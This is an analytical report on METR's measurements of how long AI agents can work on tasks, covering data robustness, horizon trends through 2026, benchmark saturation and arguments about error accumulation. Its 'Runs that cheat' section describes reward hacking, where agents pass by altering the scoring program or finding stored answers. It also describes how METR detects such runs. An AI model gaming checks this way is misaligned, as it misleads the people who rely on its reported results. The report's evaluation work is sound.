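*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published by a LessWrong user on 29 November 2026, is the most direct test so far of how much the human times matter. It treats each task's length as uncertain rather than exact, allowing for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts that METR had left out, and the tasks whose length was estimated because no baseliner had succeeded. It then carries that uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. ErnestScribbler discloses that AI wrote practically all the code, which is public along with its documentation.

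Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, which confirms that leaving out failures had made METR's published horizons too short. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners, as if METR had happened to recruit consistently fast or slow people. That moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about eight months of progress at the long-run rate.

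Witkin had predicted that confidence intervals for the human times, if anyone could calculate them, would be "enormous". Including that uncertainty widened the intervals around the agents' horizons by only 14%, so he was wrong at least about its effect on the graph. The factor of 2.3 reflects differences among METR's baseliners, who were all new to their tasks. The error in the level could exceed that, because the gap between contractors and maintainers in the pull-request test was at least twice as large. The reanalysis covered only human times, so it has no bearing on whether models had seen the solutions.

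ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but could not test this with the available data and has asked METR for the data needed. The bias is plausible because METR did try to match people to suitable tasks. It could change the doubling time because it affects long tasks more than short ones. If the best engineers did the hardest tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short by the standard of the people who did the easy ones. Correcting them would raise the horizons of recent agents more than those of older agents and make growth look faster. Witkin suspects that people without the right expertise did the long tasks, which would imply a correction in the opposite direction.

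## How the measured task lengths grew in 2025 and 2026

METR's figures for how long tasks take people are doubtful, but its results can still show how fast agents improved if the errors are similar across tasks. In January 2026 METR published horizons for ten models released in 2025. It had tested all ten on its original suite, TH1, and retested five on the enlarged TH1.1. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

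| Model | Release in 2025 | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 75 (38–132) | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 (48–235) | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 114 (56–215) | not retested |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
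| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 (59–252) | not retested |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 (81–411) | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals are wide, and those of neighbouring models overlap heavily, so METR cannot say with much confidence that GPT-5 was better than o3, or that Claude Opus 4.5 was better than GPT-5. The intervals in the first and last rows, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, do not overlap. On TH1, the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends at 94 minutes and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 begins at 110. On TH1.1, the first ends at 106 minutes and the second begins at 170.

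The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than their intervals suggest. A harder set of tasks would lower every model's horizon, so the two share much of the uncertainty, and that shared part largely cancels when they are compared.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR considered the top of the model's range on TH1, more than 20 hours, likely to be noise from limited test data. It adds that the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes.

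### The pace of 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 273 days later. The horizon on TH1.1 rose from 60 to 320 minutes over that time. This 5.3-fold increase is about 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. On TH1, the doubling time was about 115 days.

METR's 2025 paper found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, 60 minutes in February would have become about 150 minutes by late November. If growth had stopped, the best agent would have stayed at about 60 minutes. The measured 320 minutes is more than twice what the earlier trend implied and more than five times the February figure.

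The evidence against a plateau is much stronger than the evidence that growth had sped up. If METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too low and its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 too high, each by as much as the intervals allow, the horizon would still have grown from 106 minutes to 170. That unlikely combination gives a doubling time of about 400 days, which is slower than the old trend. If only the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong, and its true horizon was 106 minutes, the old trend would have reached about 264 minutes by November, well inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

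Using GPT-5.2 as the last model in the two-model calculation makes little difference to the doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR measured it the following February. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a later measurement of 12 hours as twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which puts that model at about six hours. An increase from one hour to six in about 290 days is a doubling every 112 days.

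Growth within the year was uneven. On TH1, the record rose from 94 minutes with o3 in April to 138 with GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not beat it in September. By mid-October, around the time of Karpathy's interview, the record had grown by about half a doubling in six months, which is slower than the long-run trend. Six weeks later it was 289 minutes. Companies release new models in bursts, so a few months without a record are weak evidence about the trend in either direction.

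Some people had expected a much bigger jump. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes, less than a third of that. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 up to that point, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before but not much faster.

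The 2025 results cannot rule out a later plateau. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, explains why METR fits an exponential curve rather than a logistic one, which eventually levels off. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would enormously change the predicted ceiling. For the same reason, if growth is going to level off, the measurements will look exponential until shortly before it does.

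### Why the enlarged suite shows faster growth

METR built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to TH1, removing 15 and revising 53. The new tasks all came from HCAST, its main collection, and had not passed quality checks in time for the 2025 paper. Most of the tasks removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

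The two suites give almost the same doubling time since 2019, but TH1.1 gives a shorter one for models released since 2023 or since 2024. The yearly growth in brackets is calculated from the doubling time.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 197 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold a year) | 131 days (6.9-fold a year) |
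| Released since 2024 | 109 days (10-fold a year) | 89 days (17-fold a year) |

The figures for the whole period are close partly because METR did not retest any models from before 2023. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold, so METR combined their TH1 results with the newer ones. It found that the combined results fit a straight line slightly less well.

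The two suites show different growth after 2023 because TH1.1 lowered the time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and from 5.4 to 3.5 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. From the original GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1.

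METR changed its testing software at the same time, moving from Vivaria, a system it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 7% shorter in Inspect than in Vivaria (270 minutes against 289), and it rose about 19%, to 320 minutes, when METR added the new tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, possibly because its scaffold suited them, but METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

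METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that what it measures has shifted a little. The 131-day doubling time lies just inside TH1's 95% interval for the same period (129 to 211 days). METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

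The revision matters most for the question of when growth sped up. Between the GPT-4 of November 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the horizon went from 8.5 minutes to 39 on TH1, doubling about every 180 days, and from 3.6 minutes to about 40 on TH1.1, doubling about every 114 days. From February to November 2025, it doubled every 115 days on TH1 and every 113 days on TH1.1. Growth therefore sped up sharply in 2025 on the old suite, but had already reached that pace in 2024 on the new one.

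Most of that disagreement comes from one model's horizon, which METR first estimated at 8.5 minutes and later at 3.6. The doubling time for models since 2024 has a similar weakness, because the series starts with models whose horizons were only a few minutes. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes on TH1 and five on TH1.1.

### Unequal doublings

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of a few minutes. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of about two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. They conclude that going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

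Their method borrows from the statistics of school testing. In an exam, neither the students' ability nor the questions' difficulty is known in advance, so the statistician estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Fithian treat AI systems as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. In simplified form, their model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where p is the probability that a system completes a task, α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a constant shared by all the systems. Human time comes in only as a predictor of θ, through the flexible curve that replaces METR's straight line.

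The change substantially alters the estimates for six systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. In the flat stretch, tasks of different lengths have similar difficulty, so a small gain in ability lets a system complete many more of them, and its horizon rises sharply. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same success curves.

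Growth in 2024 is therefore not directly comparable with growth in 2025, because most of the rise from 3.6 minutes to 40 on TH1.1 took place within the flat stretch. If the minutes are taken at face value, those three and a half doublings probably required less improvement than the 2.4 doublings from one hour to more than five in 2025. That would weaken the claim that progress had already accelerated in 2024 and strengthen the claim that it accelerated in 2025.

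Another result in the same paper makes that correction look unnecessary. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, α, which does not involve human time. An equal step in α multiplies a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task, so steps are comparable anywhere on the scale. After rescaling, the abilities of the leading systems fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), probably because METR fits a straight line to results on the whole suite, and the flat stretch is only a small part of it. METR's numbers for the GPT-4 generation may be wrong as minutes but roughly right about the order of the models' abilities and the distances between them.

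METR's graph therefore does not exaggerate the progress of 2024 if it is read as a measure of ability. But the ability scores come from the tasks in TH1.1, so they cannot show whether TH1 or TH1.1 had the better mix of tasks for weak models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model does not use release dates, so it has no built-in tendency to produce a smooth trend.

### The March 2026 correction and the first readings of the year

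On 3 March 2026 METR corrected the fitting error that had made progress look somewhat faster than it was, which lowered the estimated task lengths for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

The January figures in both tables predate the correction, so the TH1.1 doubling times are somewhat too short. The effect on the 2025 result is modest. If the correction cut Claude Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the task length would rise from 60 minutes to 256, and the doubling time would be about 130 days instead of 113.

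The measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 surprised people at METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had published forecasts for the year on 14 January. She estimated that the long-run trend implied a best 50% horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would exceed 15. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon.

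The rise from five hours to 12 in two and a half months would, if taken literally, be a doubling about every two months. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66. The lower end would mean almost no improvement on Claude Opus 4.5, and the upper end nearly four doublings. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. David Rein, also of METR, wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

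### A suite with too few hard tasks

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks too, which benchmark designers call saturation, the data put little upper limit on its horizon. The fitted curve then crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends on a slope estimated mostly from shorter ones.

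On TH1, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its point estimate. The extra long tasks in TH1.1 made the estimate more precise, lowering that ratio to 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6, tested on TH1.1 about a month after METR introduced it, had an upper limit 5.5 times its estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had on either suite.

METR had anticipated this. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR acknowledged in its January post that even TH1.1 had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR had also timed people on only five of the long tasks in TH1.1, compared with six in TH1, so the strongest agents' horizons depended increasingly on expert guesses about how long the tasks take people.

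On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. This lower bound is consistent with the trend but cannot show whether growth was speeding up, slowing down or holding steady. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described that model as the last point on the graph.

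The graph is also an incomplete record of the best agents. METR says it has limited capacity, gives priority to evaluations used to judge the risks of autonomous AI, and typically needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. If a missing model was better than any METR had tested, the longest horizon on the graph at that date was too low.

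### Runs that cheat

As agents improved, METR's results also came to depend on how it treated reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the work. For example, an agent might alter the program that scores it or find the stored answer. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

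A cheating run could count as a pass or as a failure, or METR could leave it out, and the horizon depends heavily on the choice. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 50, cheats in 20 and fails in 30. Suppose also that its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier worked example, with β at 0.86. If only these runs determined the fit, the results would be:

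| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate at eight hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 of 100 (50%) | 8 hours |
| Left out | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | about 14.5 hours |
| Passes | 70 of 100 (70%) | about 21 hours |

No choice is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it did not do. Counting it as failure is closest to what a user would experience, but it understates the ability of an agent that cheated on a task it could have solved. Leaving the runs out overstates the horizon if agents cheat more often on the tasks they find hardest, because it then mostly removes runs that would have failed.

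How METR scores runs that may involve cheating matters more as a suite saturates. METR now runs each task six times, so the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 give about 186 runs per agent. A strong agent's horizon depends mostly on those runs, and reclassifying 20 of them could move it by hours. The models of early 2025 had horizons of an hour or two, and METR had many more tasks near that length, so a similar number of doubtful runs would have mattered less. The fixes in TH1.1 made some tasks harder to cheat on, but METR still has to decide how to score the remaining cases.

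### The suite of November 2026

METR responded to saturation with a new task suite, TH2. Its update of 20 November 2026 is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

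Newsroom America also states that METR's original graph showed task lengths doubling every four months. That graph, from March 2025, showed them doubling about every seven months. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for models released since 2023, so the summary applies a recent growth rate to the whole series. Over a year, task lengths grow eightfold if they double every four months, and a little over threefold if they double every seven.

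Longer tasks again extend METR's measurements beyond what the best agents can do, but timing people on them is expensive. At the $50–100 an hour that METR paid its baseliners for TH1, a single attempt at a task lasting a working month of 160 hours would cost $8,000–16,000. Three successful attempts, roughly the average per HCAST task in TH1, would cost $24,000–48,000, not counting payments for failed attempts. Estimating the lengths instead would be far cheaper, but it would increase the risk of a systematic error in the times for long tasks.

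A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian had warned about another risk in extending the scale. Difficulty has a roughly linear relationship with the logarithm of human time over much of the range METR had tested, up to 30 hours. They saw no prior reason to expect this to hold for longer tasks, and suggested that some stretches may be unusually flat or steep.

If tasks of one week and one month were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would quadruple an agent's horizon. If difficulty rose steeply after a week, agents could keep improving while their horizons barely moved, which would look like the plateau that sceptics expect. Nguyen and Fithian say checks that assume a straight line cannot detect either pattern. They recommend plotting the estimated difficulty of every task against the time it takes a human and reading the horizons alongside that plot.

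## The argument that errors accumulate over long tasks

Some sceptics doubt that agents can ever be dependable on long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for most of 2025, gave this worry its best-known mathematical form. His argument concerns the way language models write, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), with each token depending on the ones before it. Researchers call such models autoregressive. LeCun's premises are:

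- Each new token has some probability, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
- That probability is the same throughout, and an error at one point makes an error elsewhere neither more nor less likely.
- Nothing the model writes later can undo an error.

If all of this holds, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

The same formula applies to agents if n counts actions instead of tokens. An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right, so that e is 1%, would finish a 10-step job 90% of the time, a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 500-step job 0.7% of the time. Cutting e to 0.1% would raise its success rate on the 500-step job to 61%, but it would finish a 5,000-step job only 0.7% of the time.

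LeCun put the argument on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University in March 2023. In posts explaining it, preserved on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can make e smaller but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" without non-autoregressive models. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he presented the formula again in September 2025, with the condition "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who then asked whether a model's training might instead pull it back towards the truth.

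The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the premises describe real systems. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing the formula with a model in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at each step. Suppose the system goes wrong on 1% of steps and, once wrong, recovers on 10% of steps. After a few dozen steps it would be on track about 91% of the time, and that figure would not fall as the task got longer.

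### A half-life for agents

METR's data offer a way to test the idea on whole tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Toby Ord is a philosopher at Oxford. His model has the same form as LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens, and it gives every agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. The half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the success rate on a task of length t is

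S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. For an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes, a 12-minute task is a fifth of a half-life, so the success rate is 2^(−0.2), or 87%. A four-hour task is four half-lives, and the success rate is 1/16, or about 6%. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

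Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them. This would mean, he noted, that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He fitted his curve to six agents in METR's data and judged that it matched roughly as well overall as METR's logistic curve, even though his has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, and he pointed out that nobody knew whether the pattern held outside METR's tasks.

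The model implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 25% (15 minutes against 59). Ord considered this difference within the margin of error. However, METR found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon across the AI models it tested. That makes the 80% horizon 17–25% of the 50% horizon, so the model's estimate was consistently too high.

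In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number k that lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on. The risk per minute is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6. For an agent with a 60-minute horizon, the table compares the success rates this implies with those from the constant-risk model and from METR's logistic curve, using the slope from the earlier worked example.

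| Task length | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

The constant-risk model overestimates success on short tasks and greatly underestimates it on long ones. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic fitting slightly better.

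People's success rates fall even more slowly with task length. The people METR tested as a human baseline succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant over time, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also offered a less interesting explanation, that the human curve combines results from people of different abilities.

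### What the falling curve can hide

Combining easy and hard tasks has the same effect as combining able and less able people. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half the tasks in a suite and ten minutes on the other half. It will complete about 50% of the 40-minute tasks and 45% of the 80-minute ones. If its risk of failure per minute were the same on every task, the rate would instead fall from 50% to 25%. The risk is still constant within each task, but the overall success rate falls more slowly because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at 40 minutes, so most of its successes at that length and beyond are on easy ones.

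Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. When METR's curve has a slope β below 1, as in the worked example, the same curve could come from agents whose risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during a task. No amount of data on success by task length would distinguish them.

Zhao addresses this with METR's repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as a single run of a 60-minute task of the same kind. If agents become less likely to fail as they go, the pairs of runs will succeed less often than the single runs, because starting afresh is riskier than continuing. If errors accumulate and make later ones more likely, the pairs will succeed more often.

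Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no evidence that risk falls during a task for any model, though he stresses that failing to detect a fall is not evidence against one. For the five strongest models on TH1, pairs of runs did better than they would if risk were constant, which suggests that risk rises. The result was weaker on TH1.1. Zhao could test five strong models using runs launched at different times, and three of them showed the same pattern. None of the ten did when he used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

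The test also requires assumptions that the data cannot verify. Repeated runs must be independent, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and a 30-minute task must behave like the first half of a 60-minute one. If long tasks are harder for agents than their length suggests, the same result would appear even if errors did not accumulate. METR's data therefore cannot show whether errors build up during a task, and Zhao concludes that finding out requires experiments on the same task at several lengths. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

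### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In one such experiment, described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompts supplied all the knowledge and planning the model needed, and a longer task only repeated the same steps more times.

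All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have had an 86% chance. The error rate was rising, so assuming constant, independent errors, as LeCun did, overestimates these models' reliability.

Part of the cause was the growing length of the model's input. To find out whether the model's own errors also contributed, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The model made more errors when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories much better but were just as vulnerable to errors in them. A possible reason is that language models learn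 to continue text to fit what came before, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* gives a similar explanation, that a model learns from human text and each token it generates takes its input slightly further from its training data.

Sinha and colleagues also found that this effect disappeared in the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most of the strongest agents of 2025, including o3 and GPT-5, also reasoned this way.

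That result is only partly reassuring, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even when the total it started from was wrong. They found that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which keeps a model from imitating its mistakes but does not correct them. An agent that builds a program on a faulty data file can do every later step perfectly and still deliver a faulty program. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including simulated online shopping, and they caution that their arithmetic task omits much of what can go wrong in real work.

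### How often agents repair their mistakes

LeCun's formula depends most on the premise that nothing can undo an error. A chatbot's answer is final once written, but an agent sees the results of its actions. If it runs a program with a typo, it gets an error message and can try again. How well the formula applies to agents therefore depends on how often these retries succeed.

To compare two generations of models, Kwa and colleagues at METR read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, from late 2024, and assigned each run to one category.

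| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task or submitting an unchecked answer | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The main evidence in METR's paper that newer models adapt better to mistakes is that repeated failures fell from 12 to two. In the transcripts, for example, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file and tried many times to fix it before giving up. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also damaged a file with a series of bad edits, but then rewrote it from scratch.

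The comparison uses small samples, and they contain only failures, so they show why runs failed but not how often the agents made or repaired errors. METR also ran o1 in a different scaffold, which generated six possible actions at each step, scored them and carried out the best one. Some of the improvement may have come from that scaffold, since it gives an agent alternatives to repeating itself.

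The rise in abandoned tasks shows that agents' ability to recover from errors is limited. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting work without checking it, though Kwa and colleagues note that o1 was failing at harder tasks. Agents can fix only the errors they notice, and METR found that every model it tested often had trouble judging its own work when there was no test or error message. In one task, agents had a file explaining how to use a software interface, but they typically guessed the commands and read the file only after an error.

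Duan, Jia and colleagues measured recovery from errors directly in *When to Intervene?* (2026). They examined 1,259 recorded runs, 986 of desktop tasks from OSWorld and 273 of tasks on websites, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three student researchers then checked every label. They counted an error as repaired when the record showed that the agent had removed the problem without outside help.

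Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78. The two groups of tasks used different models and scaffolds, and the web recordings had no screenshots, so the gap does not show that errors are harder to repair on the web. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports similar rates for two web agents, which recovered from about 36% and 31% of their departures from the path a person had taken, though not every such departure is an error.

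The desktop results include two Anthropic models released seven months apart in 2025, and the later one made fewer errors and corrected more of them.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 304 | 339 |
| Errors per run | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of errors repaired | 45.6% | 65.9% |
| Unrepaired errors per run | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Unrepaired errors per run fell by two-thirds, and the reduction in errors accounts for slightly more of that fall than the improvement in repair. Some of the difference could come from the selection of runs, because Duan and colleagues had to discard more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But the gap in repair rates was almost the same, 43.8% against 64.4%, on tasks where all three desktop models they studied had made errors.

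Only unrepaired errors do lasting damage in LeCun's formula, so their rate is what matters over a long task. The next table applies different repair rates, including the two that Duan and colleagues measured, to the earlier example of an agent that goes wrong on 1% of its steps.

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 45.6% | 95% | 58% | 7% |
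| 65.9% | 97% | 71% | 18% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 95% | 78% |

Repairing two-thirds of errors greatly improves an agent's chance of completing a 100-step task, but the agent still fails most 500-step tasks. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps as long as some errors go unrepaired, so recovery weakens LeCun's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The 95% row is hypothetical, as no model in the study came close to it.

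The effect on whole tasks was roughly what this arithmetic suggests. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired all their known errors, 20.6% when they repaired none, and 18.0% when they repaired only some. The formula is too strict, though, because it assumes that any unrepaired error makes the task fail, and about a fifth of runs with unrepaired errors succeeded.

The errors were also not independent. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues think agents may reuse what worked the first time. Alternatively, some types of error may just be easy to repair, in which case the first repair was a sign of an easy type and taught the agent nothing. All the tasks were short computer tasks, so the study does not show how well agents recover from a mistake made hours earlier.

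### How far the error rate can fall

LeCun's formula predicts that a given agent will succeed less often on longer tasks. METR has found this for every model it has tested, though the same pattern would appear if longer tasks were harder for other reasons. The formula does not predict how the error rate e will change from one model to the next, and whether progress plateaus depends on that change.

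Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's assumptions to calculate the longest task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. If s is the success rate and H is the number of steps,

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

At a 50% success rate, H is about 0.69 divided by e. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, 0.5% gives 138 and 0.1% gives 693. Halving e doubles the length of the task, so a model whose accuracy on single steps rose from 99% to 99.5% could handle tasks twice as long, though the gain would look negligible on an ordinary benchmark. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress seems to be slowing down on short tasks when it can still produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete.

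Another test measured how many numbers models could add up in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Sinha and colleagues note that models could in theory do parts of this sum in parallel, so it is probably an easier test than a chain of actions that each depend on the one before.

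Ord's first paper applies the same reasoning to METR's graph. If an agent's chance of failing per minute of human work halves every seven months, its horizon doubles every seven months at any success rate. In that simplified model, the best measured horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes during 2025 because the failure rate fell from about 1.1% to about 0.2% per minute of human work. Later analyses showed that the true pattern of failure is more complicated, but an agent with a longer horizon must still make fewer unrepaired errors in the same amount of work.

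LeCun's argument implies a plateau only if e cannot fall below some minimum, and his statement that training cannot eliminate the problem does not establish one. An agent with a half-life of 160 hours, a working month, would still fail at a rate of about 0.007% per human-minute, so it would fit his description while doing far longer tasks than any agent METR measured in 2025. Marcus's view that nobody has a principled answer to hallucination could be a reason to expect a minimum, but he did not estimate how low the error rate could go. If there is a minimum for METR's kind of software task, the agents of early 2025, with horizons of about an hour, had not reached it.

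## Success half the time and dependable success

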